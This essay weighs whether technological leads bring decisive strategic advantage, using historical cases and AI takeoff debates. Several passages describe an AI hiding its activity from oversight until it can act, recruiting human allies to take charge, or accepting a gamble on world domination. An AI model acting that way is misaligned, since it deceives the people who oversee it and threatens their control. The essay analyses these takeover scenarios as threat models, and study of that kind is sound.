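Several companies can share a lead over everyone else even when none of them is far ahead of the others. If Anthropic and OpenAI found the same weakness a week apart, the first had only a week's lead over the second, but both were ahead of the public by however long it takes someone else to find it. Their lead over the public had not ended by December 2026. Whether that lead gives anyone power depends on whether the companies act together or one government controls what both of them know.

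## How large a lead has been enough to dominate rivals?

Spanish soldiers reached Mexico in 1519 from a part of the world that was thousands of years ahead in metalworking, and they brought down the Aztec empire in little more than two years. The United States built an atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union but never dominated its rival. The length of a lead matters, but so does what the leader can do before its rivals respond.

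### The Old World and the Americas

From the end of the last ice age until Columbus, people in the Americas and the Old World had almost no contact, so they made many of the same inventions separately. Farming began in the Middle East before 8000 BC. People in Mexico were growing squash soon afterwards, but farming villages became common there only around 2000 BC. Writing appeared in Mesopotamia about 3200 BC and in southern Mexico more than two thousand years later. Andean metalworkers hammered gold and eventually made bronze, but nobody in the Americas smelted iron, which was common in the Middle East by 1000 BC.

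Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) dates the first wheeled vehicles to about 3500 BC and notes that they reached the Americas only after Columbus. Craftsmen in ancient Mexico had already made clay animals that rolled on wheels, but they had no horses or oxen to pull a cart, so the idea was of little use to them.

A participant in Katja Grace's reading group on Bostrom's book offered the Spanish conquests as a model of decisive strategic advantage, because Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each defeated an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Steel swords and armour gave each Spaniard a large advantage over opponents with stone-edged weapons, and neither the Aztecs nor the Incas had ever fought men on horseback.

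Cortés needed far more than a few hundred men to defeat the Aztecs. In June 1520 they drove him out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, killing hundreds of Spaniards. When he besieged the city the following year, he had tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other local states, who outnumbered the Spanish by perhaps fifty to one. By then smallpox had killed many of the defenders, including an emperor. Pizarro also reached Peru just after an epidemic and a civil war.

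The effects of technology, disease and allies are hard to separate because both conquests involved all three, but other expeditions help a little. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, who had the same steel, guns and horses but found no ally like Tlaxcala. Only four of them reached Mexico alive. People in Africa and Asia had long lived with smallpox and had steel and often guns of their own. Before 1800 Europeans mostly held only small coastal settlements there, according to StrategyPage's *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion*, a review of a book by the political scientist Jason Sharman.

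Sharman argues in *Myths of military revolution* that the gunpowder weapons, tactics and state-building that transformed war within Europe cannot explain Europe's early conquests overseas, because the expeditions didn't have them. He gives more weight to local allies. His argument is strongest for Asia, where Europe's technological lead was small or absent. It is weaker for Mexico, where the expeditions had a lead in steel and horses.

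Daniel Kokotajlo, who also took part in Grace's discussion, accepts that the Spanish relied on allies but doesn't think this weakens the example. A superhuman AI could recruit allies too, for instance by advising one side in a human war and ending up in charge.

### Radar in 1940

In the 1930s, engineers in at least eight countries, including Britain, Germany, the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan, developed radar largely in secret from one another. Britain had no lead in the invention itself, and German sets were in some ways more precise than Chain Home, the line of radar stations Britain built along its coast before the Second World War.

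Britain was ahead in using the information from radar. Radar operators telephoned each sighting to a central room, where staff combined the reports and resolved contradictions. Controllers then directed fighters towards the incoming aircraft by radio. During the Battle of Britain in the summer of 1940, this system let the Royal Air Force keep its fighters on the ground until German aircraft were on their way, instead of wearing out pilots and engines on patrols. Germany took perhaps another year or two to build a comparable system for its own air defence.

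Germany could have ended this lead by destroying Britain's radar stations. Its aircraft attacked several of them on August 12th, but most were working again within hours. Three days later Hermann Göring, head of the German air force, told his commanders there was probably no point in continuing the attacks. Germany had radar too, but he underestimated how much the British relied on theirs.

Radar was of little use without such a system. In December 1941 an American radar station in Hawaii detected the Japanese aircraft approaching Pearl Harbor when they were more than 100 miles away. The officer on duty assumed they were American bombers, and nobody raised the alarm.

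Britain's radar system only protected it from defeat, and its later leads in radar were short. In early 1943 British bombers began to carry a new radar set called H2S, and within days the Germans recovered one from a crashed aircraft near Rotterdam. Both countries had discovered that clouds of metal strips could blind radar, but each held back from using them in case the other copied the idea, until Britain used them in July 1943.

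### The American atomic monopoly

German chemists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and scientists in several countries soon saw that it might make a bomb possible. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. So the American lead came more from the enormous factories of the Manhattan Project than from having the idea. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union in August 1949, a gap of 49 months.

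The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of an American design, and historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. The Americans didn't know how long their lead would last. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build a bomb, and in July 1949 the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date.

For most of the four years, the United States had few bombs. It had nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949, according to figures the government later declassified. A large crew needed about two days to assemble each one, and in mid-1948 only about 30 bombers could carry them.

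One participant in Grace's group thought the United States could have attacked Soviet cities in the first year, quickly replaced its bombs and dominated the world. The figures make that very doubtful. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it.

A committee of American officers reached a similar conclusion in May 1949. They estimated that dropping 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities would kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. But they did not expect the attack by itself to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop its army from overrunning much of western Europe. The United States probably had that many bombs for only a few months before the first Soviet test. On this estimate, the American monopoly ended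 before the country had enough bombs to win a war with them alone.

Some people still wanted to use the lead. Groves wrote that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy. In April 1948 Winston Churchill, then out of office, told the American ambassador that it was time to threaten to destroy Soviet cities unless the Soviets left Berlin and eastern Germany.

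President Truman did none of this. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation, gives some of the reasons in an interview with 80,000 Hours (2026). American leaders did not expect the public to tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack, and they did not want another war or the blame for starting one. Instead, they proposed in the Baruch Plan of 1946 that an international body should control all atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused, partly because it expected the other members to outvote it.

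The monopoly also gave the United States surprisingly little influence. While it lasted, Soviet-backed communists took power across eastern Europe, and in 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin.

One of Grace's participants described a hypothetical attack with a 50 percent chance of securing world domination and a 50 percent chance of destroying the attacker. The United States would probably have refused that gamble, but an AI that cared only about the expected result might accept it.

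### The Gulf War

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead of a few decades can do. He estimates that the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq, which had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 troops and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 troops and more than 3,000 tanks.

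The coalition's advantages included guided bombs, better sensors, tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms, and early stealth aircraft. Other advanced countries had most of these technologies, so few of them were singletons. Stealth came closest, but the United States had no monopoly on the theory. In 1962, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a method for calculating how radar waves scatter off edges, and American engineers used it in the 1970s to design the F-117. The F-117 entered service in 1983, and no other country had a stealth fighter in service until China did in 2017.

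Technology doesn't fully explain the result. The political scientist Stephen Biddle points out that some American marines fought in tanks from the 1960s and also had very low losses. In his account, the Iraqis made basic mistakes, such as digging poor defensive positions, and the coalition had the skill and equipment to exploit them. The coalition also had time to prepare. The United States spent more than five months moving about half a million troops to the region, and the coalition bombed Iraq for over five weeks before the ground attack.

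Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the gap in 1991, which he estimates at 20 to 30 years, because AI might compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the usual pace, a lead of one to three years would be worth 10 to 30 years, so the leader would need at least two years to match the 1991 gap. One year would be enough only if progress were 20 to 30 times as fast as usual.

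Aschenbrenner also thinks a lead of mere months could be decisive if AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in that time. But the coalition's lead was in equipment that its troops had trained with for years, and a leader in AI would have to turn its designs into weapons before it had a comparable advantage. He answers that robot factories would multiply quickly and produce drones and missile interceptors, but somebody would still have to build the first factories.

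Even this victory gave the coalition limited control over Iraq. The coalition stopped after freeing Kuwait, its stated aim. Saddam Hussein crushed the uprisings that followed and ruled for another twelve years. Winter-Levy similarly points out that the United States lost in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite overwhelming technological superiority.

### What turned a lead into power

| Case | Lead | Did rivals develop it too? | What made it useful | What limited it |
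|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World and the Americas | Thousands of years | Farming, writing and bronze, but not iron | Steel, horses, allies and smallpox | Small numbers far from home |
| British air defence, 1940 | Perhaps a year or two | Yes | Telephones, control rooms and fighters | It could only prevent defeat |
| American atomic monopoly | 49 months | Yes, with help from spies | Large factories | Few bombs, the Soviet army and reluctance to attack |
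| Gulf War | 20 to 30 years | Most of it | Trained troops and months to prepare | The coalition's limited aims |

The most one-sided victories came from combining several technologies. An Iraqi commander who hid his tanks from aircraft still faced opponents who could see in the dark. Aschenbrenner agrees that a country can fall behind in one or two military technologies, such as hypersonic missiles, and make up for it elsewhere. He expects superintelligence to be different because it would improve nearly everything at once.

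The leader also has to manufacture what it has invented. If both sides take equally long to start production, the leader's stock when its rival completes a first weapon equals its production rate multiplied by its lead. The United States averaged three or four atomic bombs a month over its 49-month lead. At that rate, a six-month lead would have given it about twenty. Some weapons avoid this constraint, and Govind Pimpale notes in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that a cyberweapon needs only a computer, while nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium.

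A technology is hard to keep secret once it is used. Hiroshima showed every government that an atomic bomb would work, and the Soviet Union greatly expanded its programme within weeks. Secrets that lasted a long time have usually involved products that people could sell without revealing how they made them. Bostrom reports that China kept its monopoly on silk for over two thousand years, with the death penalty for anyone who revealed the technique. Silk made China money but did not give it the power to dominate Rome.

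A rival can also respond without matching the technology. The Soviet Union had no atomic bomb in 1948, but its army could have taken much of western Europe. And the side that is ahead may decide not to use its lead, even if it has every other advantage.

Leads bring domination less often than the famous cases suggest, because people remember the conquests. Cortés, who took Tenochtitlan in 1521, is much better known than Narváez or the Portuguese whom a Chinese fleet drove from the coast near Canton that same year. HistoryNet calls Spain's overthrow of the Aztec and Inca empires an aberration in the history of European expansion. Europeans controlled 35 percent of the globe by 1800, according to Hoffman's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, but a large part of that was in the Americas.

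A fairer test starts with leads and asks what came of them. Bostrom lists six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important, with the approximate time between the first country to have each and the second:

- the fission bomb, 49 months
- the fusion bomb, 36 months
- satellite launches, 4 months
- human spaceflight, 1 month
- intercontinental missiles, 4 months
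- missiles with several independently aimed warheads, 60 months

None of these leads let either country dominate the other. But all six were short and between two very strong rivals, so they are weak evidence of what a thirty-year lead would do.

### Why a front-runner in AI might win

Bostrom uses these gaps to estimate whether one AI project could get far ahead of the others. He compares them with the length of a *takeoff*, the transition from human-level AI to strong superintelligence. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leading project will probably finish it before the next one starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time. If its length is in between, either outcome is possible.

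Two projects can be in takeoff at the same time and still end up with very different capabilities. In one of Bostrom's examples, takeoff lasts a year and the leader starts six months before its rival. An AI needs nine months to reach the *crossover point*, after which it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and three more months to become strongly superintelligent. The leader becomes strongly superintelligent three months before its rival reaches the crossover point.

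This example is based on an equation. An AI's intelligence improves at a rate equal to the "optimization power" applied to it (the skilled effort that goes into improving it) divided by its "recalcitrance" (how hard it is to improve). Once the AI supplies most of the effort itself, each improvement speeds up the next.

In one version of the model, an AI doubles in ability every 18 months before crossover, and improving it gets easier as it gets better. After crossover, it takes about 7.5 months to double again, and its ability approaches infinity 18 months after crossover, though Bostrom notes that physical limits would stop this in reality. If a rival follows the same path six months later, the leader is about a quarter more capable than its rival when the leader reaches crossover. By the time the leader reaches a thousand times the crossover level, the rival is at less than four times the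 crossover level. The leader is still six months ahead, but it is now about 260 times as capable as its rival.

Those numbers depend on the assumption that improvement keeps getting easier. If the AI's ability always took the same time to double, the ratio between the leader's ability and that of a rival six months behind would stay constant.

Bostrom also gives reasons why copying might not close the gap. A rival that is too far behind may be unable to use the leader's advances. He compares this to a cyclist who falls too far back to be sheltered from the wind by the rider ahead. An AI whose parts all serve the same goals would also leak fewer secrets than a human organisation, because it would have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire or bribe.

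### Why Christiano and Grace expected less

In a reply for Grace's group, Paul Christiano shared Hanson's doubt that a small project could innovate faster than everyone else combined. He argued that such a project would usually sell its technology, because a technology is more useful when more people use it. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely.

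A larger company would need a smaller jump. By the same arithmetic, one that spends $100 billion would need about a hundredfold increase.

A reader objected that an AI project could dominate with much less than half the world's output, since it might only need to overpower the world's armies or could steal what others produced. Christiano replied that even a thousandfold increase would leave a billion-dollar team smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought governments were more likely to seize a rich AI company's assets than the company was to rob the world. But he agreed with Bostrom that a very fast jump in ability could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most people.

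Grace's doubts were partly about who would control the AI. All the copies of a system might together be more capable than humanity, but if a company sells them to thousands of customers with different goals, nobody gains the power to dominate. She also questioned whether a project would do best by keeping its AI to itself. The inventor of writing might have hoped to use it to seize power alone, but would probably have been wrong to try.

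In "Takeoff Speeds", a later essay setting out his broader view, Christiano expects the world economy to double over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, so people would notice that something extraordinary was happening. His main reason is that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one with nearly as large an effect. Rivals and governments would already have the slightly worse AI when the powerful one arrived.

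Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to this step in a discussion with Christiano, arguing that a system with 95 percent of the technology may have almost none of the effect (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). For example, he knew of no cryptocurrency that had all but one of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and handled a tenth as many transactions. An AI that could hide only 95 percent of its activity would have reason to wait, whereas one that could hide everything might act. On this view, rivals could have similar technology and still find out too late that one system had crossed a threshold.

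By late 2026 many companies and governments had powerful AI, and no developer had come close to dominating the others, which fits Christiano's view. But the world economy was still growing by only a few percent a year, as Yudkowsky expected until very late in AI's development. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree mostly about a stage that AI has not reached. Gradual progress would not rule out a dominant leader, as Kokotajlo argued, though he later withdrew part of his case.

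Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, reduce the question to three lengths of time:

- *A*, how long the leader needs to prepare an attack that would permanently disable its rival
- *D*, how long the rival needs to prepare a defence
- *L*, how far the rival is behind

The leader wins if *A* < *L* + *D*, where *A* is the time it needs to prepare an attack, *L* is its lead, and *D* is the time the rival needs to prepare a defence. If the rival is about 60 days behind, an attack takes about six days to prepare and a defence takes three, the leader will almost certainly win. If the rival is 15 days behind and an attack takes 30 days, the leader's chance of winning falls to about 0.3 percent. The length of takeoff does not affect the result if it is the same for both.

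The United States failed to dominate the Soviet Union because *A*, the time it needed to build a force that could disable its rival, was longer than its 49-month lead. The leading AI developers were apparently months apart in 2026, so a leader would need an attack that it could prepare in much less than 49 months.

### Whether a lead could defeat nuclear weapons

A country with nuclear weapons already has a defence. If enough of its weapons would survive an attack, it can threaten to destroy the attacker's cities, however far behind it is in AI. LawAI argues in a commentary that if this threat still works, the winner of the race to build advanced AI won't "rule the world".

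Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a couple of years in AI would be enough to remove a rival's nuclear deterrent. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage the weapons, and factories could produce thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar prediction from Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who compare a country that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

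Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, doubt that this would work. An attacker would have to find nearly all its rival's weapons at the same time, and a single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads. Submarines hide in tens of millions of square miles of noisy water that blocks radar. A country can protect mobile launchers with netting and decoys, which don't require advanced AI. Cutting off the rival's leaders may not be enough, because British submarines carry sealed letters that may tell their commanders to retaliate if an attack has destroyed the country.

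An attacker could miss some of a country's missile launchers even with a very high chance of destroying each one. Suppose the country has 300 separate launchers and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each. The chance of destroying all 300 is only about 5 percent, and on average three would survive. Even at 99.9 percent, the attacker would have about a one in four chance of missing at least one. Nobody could rehearse the whole attack to check these figures, and a president would have to risk the country on an AI's claim that it had found every launcher.

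Some strategists would accept less than perfect success, because losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. But a leader would still need a strong reason to risk losing two.

Pimpale (2026) makes the best case for the other side in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. He argues that the cost of countering nuclear weapons has protected them more than physics has. If an interceptor costs $10 million and a missile costs $1 million, a country can always build more missiles than its rival can stop. AI that automated most engineering and office work might cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, while a country without such AI still paid $1 million per missile. By the mid-2030s, the leader might be able to afford satellites that track submarines and launchers everywhere, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

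This plan requires a lead much longer than a few months. The leader would have to launch the satellites and interceptors over several years, in full view of its rival. If the rival's AI was only six months behind, the rival's costs would start to fall six months after the leader's. Pimpale recognises that the rival could build more launchers, sabotage the leader's AI or negotiate a treaty, but he thinks these responses would have to come early.

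A breakthrough in software would give less warning. Winter-Levy points out that a country might suddenly become much better at analysing the satellite images and intercepted signals it already collects, and its rivals might not notice. AI might also find ways into the computer networks that control nuclear weapons. He considers cyberattacks the hardest part of the problem to assess. If AI improved faster than other countries could adapt, they could face dangerous periods when their weapons were vulnerable.

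AI might also make weapons easier to hide. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes researcher Edward Geist's view that AI could be a "fog of war machine", better at deceiving an enemy than at seeing through deception.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country afraid of falling behind might steal the leader's models or resort to sabotage or even a missile strike. The leader would therefore be in the most danger just before it gained a decisive advantage, unless it kept its progress secret.

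Nuclear weapons protect only the nine countries that have them and the allies those countries are willing to defend. The combined economy of the United States and South Korea is about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet they still cannot force it to give up what it cares about most. Most other countries have no such deterrent, so a leader in AI could gain great power over them and still fall short of world domination as Bostrom defines it.
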